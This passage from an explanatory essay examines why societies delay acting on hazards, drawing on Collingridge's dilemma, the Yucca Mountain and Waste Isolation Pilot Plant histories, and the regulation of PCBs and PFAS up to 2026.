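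For a technological hazard, the uncertain voters might be workers at a chemical plant who don't know whether the substitute will be made at their site or elsewhere. Toxicology research won't resolve their uncertainty, because it is about jobs. A trial in one region could show who gains and who loses. The government could also promise to compensate the losers, but Fernandez and Rodrik point out that once the reform has passed, the winners are a majority and have an incentive to break the promise. If the workers foresee this, the offer won't change their votes.

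### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that societies can control a technology most easily before they know what it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". By then, businesses have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it.

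In the chemical example, this means that acting costs more after the wait. If the substitute would cost $120 million next year instead of $60 million, because more factories would need refitting, waiting nets $32 million at best and beats acting now only while *f* is below 0.15. If the cost would rise to $150 million, waiting is no better than acting now, even if all the harm can still be avoided.

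Waiting also gives the technology more defenders. Firms that have spent money on it will resist paying to replace it, so a sensible wait for evidence can lead to a war of attrition. This drawback seems underrated. Analysts usually leave it out when they calculate option value, because they assume that a government that learns the truth will be able to act on it.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping alternatives available. His warning signs were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Following this advice can cost more, since large plants are often cheaper to run. It also doesn't help much with a technology that society has already adopted.

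*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, concludes from several decades of experience that the dilemma is real but often less severe than Collingridge feared. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, and regulators who already understand a pollutant don't need to start again when a new machine emits it. They have had much more trouble when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, as with the smog that forms from car exhaust, because the science was unsettled and a large industry already depended on the product.

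The article also describes a case in which researchers delayed the technology rather than the rules. When scientists began combining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread catastrophically. Researchers stopped the work while they assessed the danger, then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules. They could do this because the field was small, its members knew each other, and public agencies controlled much of the funding. No catastrophe followed, although the article acknowledges that this may have been luck. Option value supported pausing the work because researchers could resume it at any time but might not have been able to recall an escaped organism.

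### How to tell which kind of delay it is

People in a deadlock rarely admit that they are waiting for someone else to pay. They are more likely to ask for further study, so an outsider has to look at what they do to recognize the deadlock.

Funded research with a decision date is the best sign that waiting is reasonable. The date guards against the repeated one-year postponements described above. It helps to set the date before the results arrive and to say what will happen if they are inconclusive, so that an inconclusive study doesn't become the argument for another one.

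Someone who is really waiting for information should want to keep *f* low in the meantime. A government might cap emissions at their current level, stop new uses of a chemical, or at least measure how much harm is becoming unavoidable. A party that refuses even cheap, reversible precautions is either very confident that the hazard is small, in which case it isn't waiting for evidence, or worried about who will bear the cost.

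How the parties react to new evidence and new terms is probably a better sign of whether they are deadlocked than anything they say. People waiting for information change their position when a good study comes out, and a better offer of compensation shouldn't affect their view of the science. People in a deadlock may accept every finding and still refuse to move, then settle quickly when the terms improve. Other signs of deadlock in Alesina and Drazen's cases are broad agreement that something must be done, a series of failed proposals that differ mainly in who pays, and a final settlement that closely resembles a proposal that failed earlier.

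None of these signs is reliable alone. Companies that profit from delay can fund research and promote doubt about its results, so a research programme is weak evidence that waiting is reasonable unless someone independent chooses the questions. Honest research also runs late, so one missed deadline may just be bad luck. Within a coalition, some members may want more evidence while others want better terms, and both groups will vote for the same postponement. They are easiest to tell apart after the results come in, because the members who wanted evidence then have no further reason to wait.

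## How the United States chose a nuclear waste site and failed to open it

Congress designed the American disposal programme so that no single region would carry the whole burden, then abandoned that design within five years.

### From two repositories to one

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the Department of Energy to choose two repository sites by comparing candidates on scientific grounds. Most people expected the first to be in the West and the second in the East, where most of the reactors are. Congress limited the first repository to 70,000 metric tons until the second opened, which gave westerners some assurance that they wouldn't get all the waste. A state could veto a site on its land, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override the veto. The department then signed contracts with the utilities, which agreed to pay a fee on nuclear electricity in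 return for the department starting to collect their spent fuel by the 1998 deadline.

The bargain broke down in May 1986, when the department narrowed the western candidates to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Hanford in Washington State. On the same day it suspended the eastern search, saying the country would produce less waste than expected. But it had recently named possible sites in seven states, including New Hampshire and Wisconsin, and midterm elections were six months away. Many westerners concluded that the East had got out of its half of the deal.

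By 1987 the estimated cost of studying each western site in depth had passed $1 billion. That December, Congress amended the Act so that the department could study only Yucca Mountain, a change Nevadans still call the "Screw Nevada" bill. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State. Nevada had four members of Congress, and one of them, Harry Reid, had been in the Senate for less than a year.

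The technical case for the site was respectable. It is a dry ridge on federal land beside the old nuclear test site, and the waste would lie about 300 metres below the surface and about the same distance above the water table. But Congress had stopped the comparison of three sites before it was finished, so nobody could show Nevadans that theirs was the best. The decision resembles Jacobs's case of British pensions, in which a government with a safe majority moved a loss onto people who couldn't stop it.

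### The override, the application and the withdrawal

In February 2002, after 14 more years of study, President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain to Congress. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed the site in April. The House voted 306 to 117 in May to override his veto, and the Senate did the same in July.

The licence application took another six years, partly because of a dispute over how long the radiation limits should apply. The Environmental Protection Agency had limited radiation doses for the first 10,000 years, although a National Academy of Sciences panel had advised that the highest doses might come much later. A federal appeals court threw out the 10,000-year cutoff in 2004, and the agency eventually extended the period to a million years. The department filed its application with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2008, ten years after it was due to start collecting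 fuel.

By then Reid was the Senate majority leader, and Barack Obama was promising voters that he would stop the project. In 2010 his administration asked the commission to let it withdraw the application "with prejudice", which meant the department could never submit it again. According to the House committee memo in Hill Heat, it did so for policy reasons, not technical ones. The administration also closed the office that ran the programme, on which the government had spent about $15 billion.

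The administration lost the legal argument but still got most of what it wanted. The commission's licensing judges ruled that the department could not withdraw an application that Congress had told it to file. The commission then suspended its review for lack of money. Washington State and South Carolina, which both hold large amounts of waste from nuclear weapons production, sued along with several private parties. In August 2013, a federal appeals court ordered the commission to resume the review.

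The commission's staff finished their safety review in 2015. They found that the design met the safety requirements, including those for the million years after closure, but advised against authorising construction until the department had acquired the necessary land and water rights. The department and the commission would also have to resolve about 300 formal objections before a final decision. That work has not begun because Congress has not funded it, and the judges could only make the commission spend the money it had left. The Trump administration requested funds to revive the project in each budget for fiscal years 2018 to 2020, and Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In February 2020, an election year, President Trump told Nevadans that he had heard them, and his administration stopped requesting the funds.

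Obama had meanwhile appointed a Blue Ribbon Commission, led by the former congressman Lee Hamilton and the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, to propose another approach. It was instructed not to judge Yucca Mountain or name other sites. In January 2012 the commission recommended host consent, a rule that a community must agree to a facility and can refuse or withdraw. It also recommended that a new organisation devoted solely to nuclear waste take over from the department, with direct access to the utilities' fees.

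The department endorsed consent-based siting in 2013 but did not publish a draft procedure until January 12, 2017, eight days before Obama left office. Most of the other recommendations needed legislation that Congress never passed. The 1987 amendment therefore still makes Yucca Mountain the only site the department may consider for a repository, even though work there has stopped.

### What the breach of contract costs

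After the government failed to collect the utilities' fuel in 1998 as promised, they sued for the cost of storing it. Judges ruled that the government was in breach and could not pay the damages out of the utilities' own fees. The money therefore comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for claims against the United States, and Congress does not vote on the payments. They came to $500 million in fiscal year 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025, according to the memo in Hill Heat. The department estimates that it could owe as much as $44 billion on top of the $12.2 billion already paid.

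Even the 2025 payment was less than 0.02% of federal spending. It would have taken about two thirds of the annual budget of the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, which is roughly $1.7 billion. But charging that office would have punished officials who couldn't end the breach, because they needed money from Congress to open Yucca Mountain. A better penalty would fall on something that members of Congress care about, or at least require them to vote for the payments in public.

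The department responded to its growing liability by rewriting the contract for new reactors in the late 2000s, when companies were planning new plants (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026, *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*). Under the amended contract, the department does not have to finish collecting a reactor's fuel until ten years after the operating licence expires. Reactors usually get a 40-year licence and a 20-year extension, so the deadline for a typical new plant would fall about 70 years after it starts up.

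The department also limited what it would owe if it missed that distant deadline. Damages cannot exceed $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and the department may owe nothing if the delay results from the "acts or inaction of Congress". Congress's refusal to fund disposal is the main reason for the current breach, so that exception could cover the most likely kind of failure. The department invited public comment on the original contract in 1983, but it did not publish the amended text in the Federal Register, and Bowen and Ponangi found no sign that it had explained the changes.

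The cap is less drastic than it looks. It is worth nearly $8 million in today's money, so it would have cut the 2025 payments, which averaged about $15 million for each of the 75 sites, roughly in half. The postponement weakens the incentive more. No official now in office will have to worry about a $5 million penalty due in 70 years, and its present value is about $630,000 at a discount rate of 3% and about $44,000 at 7%.

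Taxpayers already faced a huge bill for the old contracts, and Bowen and Ponangi call the department's wish to avoid another one understandable. They suggest that Congress press the department to restore an earlier deadline, or at least hold hearings, though they think the Justice Department might object to taking on new liability. Meanwhile, the government is encouraging companies to build reactors but offering them worse terms for the waste.

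### Why nobody gave in

Spent fuel is stored in 33 states, and people in each of them would gain a little if it were removed. Nevada has no nuclear power stations but would have received all of it. Its politicians could therefore make Yucca Mountain their first priority for decades, while those from Illinois or Pennsylvania had many other priorities. Nevada also became more important to presidential candidates, because from 2008 it held one of the first contests for the Democratic nomination and its general elections were often close. A promise to stop the repository could win votes there and lose very few elsewhere.

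Nevada blocked the repository once it had a powerful senator and a sympathetic president, and once the project needed a new appropriation every year. Opposition alone had not been enough, since the state was just as hostile in 1987 and 2002 and lost both times. Congress could override the state's veto with one vote in each house, but building and running a repository would have required decades of funding, which Nevada's allies could try to block in every budget.

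The other states could tolerate losing because the fuel was safe enough where it was. Operators cool it in pools for several years and then seal it in dry casks, which are steel canisters inside thick concrete. In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that this storage could continue indefinitely if operators replaced the casks about once a century. Good casks made delay much easier to tolerate, which prolongs a war of attrition.

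The damages further weakened the pressure to end the delay. Maine Yankee, a company whose only reactor closed in the 1990s, now exists to guard some 60 casks of spent fuel on the coast of Maine, at a cost of around $10 million a year. The company lobbies for the fuel's removal, but it can sue for its storage costs every few years and recover most of them. Electricity customers have also had less to complain about since 2014, when a court order made the department stop collecting the disposal fee. These remedies were fair to the people who received them, but they compensated those with the strongest reasons to demand a repository and left the bill with taxpayers, most of whom don't know they are paying it.

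By the tests in the previous section, this delay was a deadlock rather than a reasonable wait. The casks were holding up, and a site chosen with local consent might have been worth waiting for. But the administration named no finding that would change its mind about Yucca Mountain, and the staff's favourable safety review in 2015 changed almost nobody's position. Waiting for a better site would also have required a search, which the 1987 amendment did not allow.

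With no permanent repository open, private companies have offered to store the waste temporarily. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed one site in Texas in 2021 and another in New Mexico in 2023, and both states passed laws to keep the waste out. The Supreme Court rejected Texas's challenge to its site in 2025, but the company behind the New Mexico site abandoned its project that year. Officials in both states feared that temporary storage would become permanent without a repository.

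### A repository that opened

The United States does have one working deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed about 655 metres under the desert near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Congress authorised it in 1979, and it began accepting waste 20 years later, in March 1999, after coming close to stalling more than once.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant holds transuranic waste rather than spent fuel. This waste is mainly clothing, tools, rags and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar elements during the making of nuclear weapons. Most of it gives off little heat, and workers can handle most of the drums without heavy shielding. This made the engineering much simpler than for spent fuel, but it did less to settle the political dispute, because the plutonium lasts just as long and people were frightened of it.

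Local leaders in Carlsbad, New Mexico, wanted the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant because the town's potash mines were in decline. In the early 1970s, after a similar project in Lyons, Kansas, failed, they invited federal officials to look at the salt beds near the town. The state government was more suspicious. New Mexico's attorney general sued in 1981, and a successor sued again in 1991 when the Department of Energy tried to open the plant without an act of Congress.

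New Mexico got limits it could enforce. The 1981 settlement gave the state a formal role in the project, and a 1992 law banned spent fuel and high-level waste from the plant and capped the volume of waste it could hold. The law also required the Environmental Protection Agency to certify the plant before it opened and every five years afterwards. The 1987 amendment offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once fuel arrived, if it gave up its right to object, but Nevada refused. New Mexico received about $20 million a year, so the size of the payment can't explain why New Mexico accepted its site and Nevada didn't.

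From 1978, New Mexico also had its own experts, a small, federally funded team of scientists called the Environmental Evaluation Group, who checked the department's work for the state. They objected to the first design for a transport container, which had vents and only one layer of containment, and the department replaced it with a sealed, double-layered one. Residents could see that criticism led to changes. Nevada had technical staff too, but they worked for an agency whose purpose was to defeat the repository, and federal officials treated them as opponents.

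Delay also caused more trouble for the federal government. In 1988 Idaho's governor, Cecil Andrus, refused to accept any more waste from Rocky Flats, a weapons factory in Colorado that was running out of storage space. The department now might have to close the factory unless it opened the New Mexico plant. Nothing comparable happened with spent fuel, because a utility that ran out of room in its pool could buy another cask.

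With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Accepting only less dangerous waste was probably necessary, since New Mexico insisted on keeping spent fuel out and later resisted even temporary storage of it. But that doesn't explain why the lawsuits stopped. The enforceable limits and the state's own reviewers seem a better explanation.

On February 14, 2014, a waste drum burst underground at the plant. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed nitrate salts in it with an organic, wheat-based cat litter instead of the usual mineral kind, and the mixture overheated. About 20 workers received low doses of radiation, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped to the surface. The plant stopped accepting waste for nearly three years. The salt had not failed, but the accident happened only 15 years after the plant opened,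 and the department's safety case covered 10,000 years. The Environmental Evaluation Group had closed in 2004 after losing its federal funding, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

On the four outcomes, the two sites compare as follows:

| Outcome | Yucca Mountain | Waste Isolation Pilot Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision taken | Yes, in 1987 and 2002 | Yes, in 1979 and 1992 |
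| Kept in force | In law only; the project stopped in 2010 | Yes, under presidents of both parties |
| Carried out | No | Yes, 20 years after approval and with a long stoppage |
| Hazard reduced | No spent fuel isolated | Partly; much weapons waste is underground and more is waiting |

### The 2026 offer to the states

The second Trump administration has tried to make hosting nuclear waste more attractive by combining it with projects that states want. On January 28, 2026, the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine waste disposal with uranium enrichment, fuel factories, reprocessing, new reactors and data centres. States had to propose private partners, ways to share the financial risk and plans to involve local communities, according to Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026).

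The department received 28 applications from 26 states, and in July it signed memorandums with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) estimates that the campuses could bring up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. West Virginia signed a memorandum in September. On December 1 the department picked Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026).

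None of this yet obliges any state to take waste. The State of Oklahoma's *Memorandum of understanding with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) commits both sides to negotiate, but it obligates no money, gives nobody a right to sue and authorises no facility. Federal support would be temporary and would depend on appropriations and legal authority, according to ANS's *DOE lays out fuel cycle goals in RFI to states*. The binding commitments are still the contracts with utilities and the law that names Yucca Mountain.

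The administration will need Congress to act before it can build a repository anywhere other than Yucca Mountain. The White House wants to move past Yucca Mountain as the sole repository and send waste to willing states, and its draft principles would change federal law so that the department could work with those states (Northey and Camacho, 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). In August, Nevada's two senators, both Democrats, announced a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, which fits the White House's plan, as Portuondo (2026) noted in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*. This agreement between a Republican president and Nevada's Democrats is new. But if Congress passed the bill without the rest of the plan, the country would have no authorised site.

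The offer addresses one cause of the deadlock, because states are competing for a campus, whereas Nevada was resisting an order. It is less clear that they want the waste. The Associated Press story *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (WGAU, 2026) says, "Five states have agreed to accept nuclear waste". But none of the five governors mentioned waste in the department's announcement, where they talked about jobs, energy and national security. A state that wants the reactors and factories has good reason to negotiate those first and leave the repository until later. The department could prevent this by tying each stage of federal support to progress on disposal.

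Utah's proposed campus is in Tooele County, where a group of utilities tried and failed to store spent fuel. In 2006 the group won a federal licence to keep 40,000 tons on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, whose leaders had agreed. Utah's politicians fought the plan, the Interior Department blocked it, and the utilities gave up in 2012. The current governor, Spencer Cox, supports the campus, and legislators are preparing a bill that could allow permanent disposal there. But KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus* reports that Carmen Valdez of the environmental group HEAL Utah wants the state to bar waste from elsewhere.

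In January the department hoped the first facilities would be running in 2027, but its December announcement gave no date for finishing the agreements. Term limits require the governors of Tennessee and Oklahoma to leave office in January 2027, so their successors will have to decide whether to sign.

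## How persistent pollutants stayed in use after warnings

The manufacturers of PCBs and PFAS knew far more about the dangers of these chemicals than regulators did, and knew it years earlier. In the American dispute over where to put spent nuclear fuel, by contrast, politicians fought for decades but all had the same facts about how dangerous it was.

### PCBs, from sick workers to a ban

PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) barely burn and don't conduct electricity, so engineers liked them for transformers, where ordinary oil could catch fire. American production began in 1929. Monsanto bought the manufacturer in 1935 and supplied nearly all of the US market from then on.

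In 1936 three workers died of liver disease after handling chlorinated waxes from the Halowax company, and others developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist who investigated for the company, reported in 1937 that PCBs damaged the livers of rats. The human evidence was unclear because the men had breathed a mixture of chemicals, and companies treated the illness as a factory ventilation problem. For the next three decades almost nobody asked where PCBs went after they left the factory.

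Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, discovered PCBs in wildlife by accident. While measuring the pesticide DDT, he kept finding traces of another substance, which took him two years to identify. In 1966 he reported PCBs in fish, in a white-tailed eagle, and in the hair of his wife and baby daughter. Museum feathers showed that eagles had been absorbing PCBs since the 1940s. In 1968 PCBs leaked into rice oil at a Japanese factory, and well over a thousand people fell ill. Scientists later blamed most of the poisoning on more toxic compounds that form when PCBs get hot, but it still drew attention to PCBs.

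Governments then moved fairly quickly. Japan stopped production in 1972, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 1973 to confine PCBs largely to sealed equipment. The US Congress ordered a ban in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which singled out no other chemical by name. The ban on manufacture took effect in 1979, 42 years after Drinker's report but only 13 after Jensen's.

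Owners could mostly keep the transformers they had, so a large stock remained. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, set its members deadlines of 2025 to stop using equipment containing PCBs and 2028 to dispose of the waste safely. In 2022 the environmental chemist Lisa Melymuk and colleagues estimated that at most 30% of countries were on track for 2028, and that over 10 million tonnes of contaminated oil, equipment and other material remained. Czechia and the Canadian province of Ontario had eliminated 99% of their pure PCBs in ten years. Most of the remaining material is in countries that lack the means to destroy it, and many of them have almost certainly missed the 2025 deadline.

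### What 3M and DuPont knew

PFAS are a large class of synthetic chemicals containing carbon–fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. The early history mostly concerns two of them, PFOS and PFOA. 3M used PFOS and its relatives in Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam. It also made PFOA, which DuPont bought from 1951 to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

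DuPont's toxicologists found in 1961 that PFAS enlarged the livers of rats, and they advised handling the chemicals with extreme care. In 1975 two university scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, told 3M that they had found an unidentified fluorine compound in blood from American blood banks, and asked whether it could come from the company's products. 3M pleaded ignorance. Its own laboratory soon matched the compound to PFOS, but the company did not disclose the match. In 1978 it had to end a trial of PFOS on monkeys after 20 days because every monkey given the chemical had died.

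After 3M reported eye defects in the offspring of rats exposed to PFOA, DuPont checked on seven babies born to women who had worked with the chemical and found that two had eye or face defects. Seven births are too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but DuPont moved women out of that work in 1981 and did not tell regulators about the babies. In 1984 its employees collected tap water from communities around the plant and found PFOA in it. Residents didn't learn of this until about 2000.

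3M changed course because of a discovery in 1997, when its chemist Kris Hansen found PFOS in blood-bank samples that she had expected to be clean. Blood taken from American military recruits during the Korean War, before products made with such chemicals were common, contained none. 3M told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1998 and announced in May 2000 that it would phase out PFOS and related chemicals, including PFOA. The company still maintained that they were safe at the levels found in people's blood. The affected products made up only about 2% of 3M's sales, which must have made the phase-out easier. DuPont, which had no comparable replacement for PFOA in making Teflon, started to produce its own PFOA.

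### A lawsuit that paid for the science

The public learned most of this history through a lawsuit filed in 1999 by Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a landfill that DuPont used near Parkersburg. A court ordered the company to hand over its files, and Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, read about 110,000 pages. In March 2001 he sent the EPA nearly 1,000 pages of evidence. The agency accused DuPont of illegally withholding what it knew about the risks of PFOA, and in 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million. That was the largest civil penalty the agency had obtained under its own procedures, but DuPont's sales that year were more than $25 billion.

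Bilott's next case covered about 70,000 people in six water districts on both sides of the Ohio River. DuPont settled it in 2004, and under the settlement the two sides chose three independent epidemiologists, whose research DuPont paid for. If they found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, meaning that a link was more likely than not, DuPont would stop disputing that PFOA could cause that disease in these residents, and residents with the disease could sue. If they found no link, the residents would lose the right to sue over that disease.

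About 69,000 people gave blood samples and health histories and were paid $400 each. In 2011 and 2012 the scientists reported probable links with kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. They found no probable link with dozens of other conditions, including diabetes, strokes and birth defects. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off two years earlier, settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million, an average of about $189,000 each.

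Waiting was reasonable under these terms. The research had funding and independent leaders, and both sides had agreed in advance on the consequences of each possible answer. DuPont also had to pay for water filters in the meantime, so less harm accumulated while the scientists worked. Unfortunately, this agreement came more than 40 years after the company's first animal tests.

Water suppliers across the country later used the same evidence. Thousands of cases, mostly over firefighting foam, went to a single federal court in South Carolina. In June 2023, with the first trial about to start, 3M agreed to pay public water systems at least $10.3 billion over 13 years. Three companies descended from the old DuPont agreed to pay $1.185 billion, and in 2024 the foam maker Tyco and the chemical company BASF agreed to pay a combined $1.07 billion. None of the companies admitted liability. The total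 would cover about eight years of the EPA's estimated cost of meeting its limits on PFAS in drinking water, and the utilities think the real cost will be much higher.

### Why the restrictions took so long

American law required regulators to prove harm before they could act, and often before they could demand the data to prove it. The Toxic Substances Control Act let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without testing. To make a company test one, the EPA generally had to show that it might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it. To restrict one, the agency also had to find the "least burdensome" way of removing the risk. A court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991 for failing that standard, and the agency rarely tried to restrict existing chemicals under the act again until Congress relaxed the standard in 2016.

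In 2007 the European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies with REACH, a law that requires them to supply safety data before selling a chemical. This "no data, no market" principle has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), because regulators still lack enough information to judge the hazards of most of them. The auditors also found that the EU takes five years on average to restrict a single PFAS. Companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. At that rate, regulators working on 20 at a time would need about 350 years to restrict them all, and companies could introduce more in the meantime.

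Manufacturers also had more influence over the evidence than anyone else, because they ran or paid for most of the early studies. Monsanto hired Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories to study PCBs in rats. In a 1975 draft report, the firm described one PCB mixture as slightly tumour-causing. Monsanto asked it to write instead that the mixture did not appear to cause cancer, and the firm agreed. A jury later convicted three of the firm's managers of fraud over tests of other products.

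Nadia Gaber and colleagues, who analysed internal documents from DuPont and 3M in 2023, concluded that the companies had evidence of PFAS toxicity by 1970, some 40 years before public health researchers did. Managers may have understood less at the time than the documents now suggest, because swollen livers in rats did not establish that PFAS caused cancer in people, and 3M's studies of its own workers had found no clear pattern of disease. However, the companies could have shown those results and the blood measurements to outside scientists if they had found the results reassuring.

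Companies often replaced a banned chemical with a similar one, which regulators then had to investigate from the beginning. Eight manufacturers agreed with the EPA in 2006 to eliminate PFOA by 2015. DuPont replaced it with GenX, a smaller molecule that leaves the body faster but also persists in the environment. Scientists found GenX downstream of the DuPont plant in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water. The European auditors report that such substitutions are common after a PFAS restriction. Manufacturers also replaced PCBs in some sealants and metalworking oils with chlorinated paraffins, which turned out to be persistent pollutants too.

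Option value often favours restricting persistent pollutants, because a company can resume production but nobody can remove the chemicals from the ocean.

### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

The treaty began with 12 chemicals, including PCBs and DDT, and members have since added more through a procedure with five stages:

1. A member proposes a chemical and submits the evidence.
2. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts screens it for persistence, build-up in living things, long-distance transport and harm. One test of persistence is whether half of it remains in water after two months.
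3. The committee writes a risk profile, which asks whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to justify global action. A lack of full scientific certainty can't stop the proposal at this stage.
4. The committee compares the costs of possible controls and looks for substitutes.
5. The members decide at their conference, normally held every two years, whether to eliminate or restrict the chemical.

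PFOA went through this procedure in four years. The EU proposed it in 2015, the committee finished the risk profile in 2016 and its main evaluation of controls in 2017, and the conference voted to eliminate it in 2019. PFOS also took four years, from 2005 to 2009, and PFHxS, which some companies had used in place of PFOS, took five, from 2017 to 2022.

Members of the Stockholm Convention normally decide by consensus, but a three-quarters majority is enough if they can't agree. They first took a vote in 2015, when India objected to listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. A country can opt out of a listing within a year, and some members are bound by a new listing only if they accept it. Countries can also register exemptions for particular uses, usually for five years with a possible extension. These terms make a listing easier to adopt but less demanding. The 2009 listing of PFOS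 permitted so many uses, from metal plating to insect bait, that it restricted the chemical without ending production.

In 2023 the conference listed the pesticide methoxychlor, the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus, and UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. In 2025 it added the pesticide chlorpyrifos, a group of long-chain PFAS, and medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which industry had used to replace the short-chain ones listed in 2017. That brought the total to 37 entries. Several cover a group of related compounds, so members have partly moved away from judging one chemical at a time.

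The United States signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001 but never ratified it. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress would also have to change chemical and pesticide laws so the EPA could carry out the treaty. Several bills failed in the 2000s, largely because legislators couldn't agree on what should happen when other countries added a new chemical to the treaty. Some wanted the addition to lead quickly to American controls, while others wanted the EPA to do a new weighing of costs and benefits each time. American officials attend the convention's meetings as observers and have no vote.

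### American limits and a European ban, both unfinished

The Biden administration set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024. The limits were 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, according to Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*. A separate rule covered mixtures of the last three and PFBS. It divided each chemical's concentration by a reference level and required the sum of the results to be no more than 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and GenX would meet the individual limits but fail the mixture rule, since 6/10 + 6/10 = 1.2.

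In May 2026 the Trump administration proposed to drop the mixture rule and the limits for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. It also proposed to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let suppliers apply for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. Neither proposal was final by November 21. The administration had already asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rules it wanted to drop, arguing that the EPA had skipped a required step for public comment. In January the court refused to do so without a full hearing, and it heard the case in September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The administration probably chose to argue that the rules were never valid because the Safe Drinking Water Act forbids the EPA to weaken an existing standard.

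The same court upheld a different rule in August, according to SEJ's *Court Upholds EPA Rule Forcing Polluters To Pay For PFAS Pollution* (2026). That rule classes PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances, which lets the government make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. Water utilities fear they could be liable too, because they handle PFAS that others put in the water. The ruling did not resolve this concern, according to Westerling's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS*.

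The EU is considering a much broader restriction, covering about 14,000 PFAS at once, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed it in January 2023. The last committee opinion came on November 19, 2026, almost five and a half years after the five authorities registered their intention to propose it, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The European Commission plans to propose legislation in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Member states must then vote on it.

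Working on the whole class has delayed action on individual chemicals. The auditors found that the EU had started no other new PFAS restrictions since the 2023 proposal. If member states reject the broad ban or weaken it with many exemptions, Europe will have lost years in which it could have dealt with the worst chemicals individually. Some countries have acted without waiting for the EU. France, for example, banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026.

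### The case for and against banning a class

Manufacturers object that PFAS have little in common except their chemistry. Fluoropolymers such as Teflon are huge molecules that mostly can't enter living cells, and surgeons have implanted them in patients for decades. Chipmakers need PFAS to etch circuits and handle corrosive liquids. Some refrigerants that replaced CFCs also count as PFAS under the EU's definition. Manufacturers argue that a ban on the whole class would remove useful, low-risk products because of the harm PFOA and PFOS did, and that regulators should judge each substance by its own hazards.

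A product can be harmless in use and still cause pollution during manufacture or disposal. For example, people around Parkersburg drank water contaminated with PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon. Persistence is also a hazard in itself, because the chemicals accumulate as companies keep releasing them. The five authorities estimated that without further action, about 4.4 million tonnes of PFAS would enter the environment over 30 years.

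The EU's two expert committees accepted parts of both arguments. The risk committee, which looks at hazards and emissions, supported restricting the whole group, and the economic committee supported exemptions for particular uses, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. Any exempted use should come with extra controls, such as labels and disposal instructions, according to slides from ECHA (2026), the chemicals agency that hosts the committees. Environmental groups want few exemptions and strict time limits on them, as EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) explains.

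A ban with exemptions seems better than either extreme, mainly because a company that wants to keep using a PFAS would have to show that it has no good substitute, whereas at present a regulator must show that the PFAS is harmful. The company knows far more about its own product, so it can usually make its case faster than the regulator can. The danger is that exemptions become permanent. Under the original proposal, some could run for 13.5 years, so even if the restriction takes effect in 2028, the last of those uses would end in about 2041.

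### What ended the delays

Much depends on when outsiders got hold of the evidence:

| Chemical | First warning | Widespread exposure becomes public | Major restriction | Years from first warning | Years from publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
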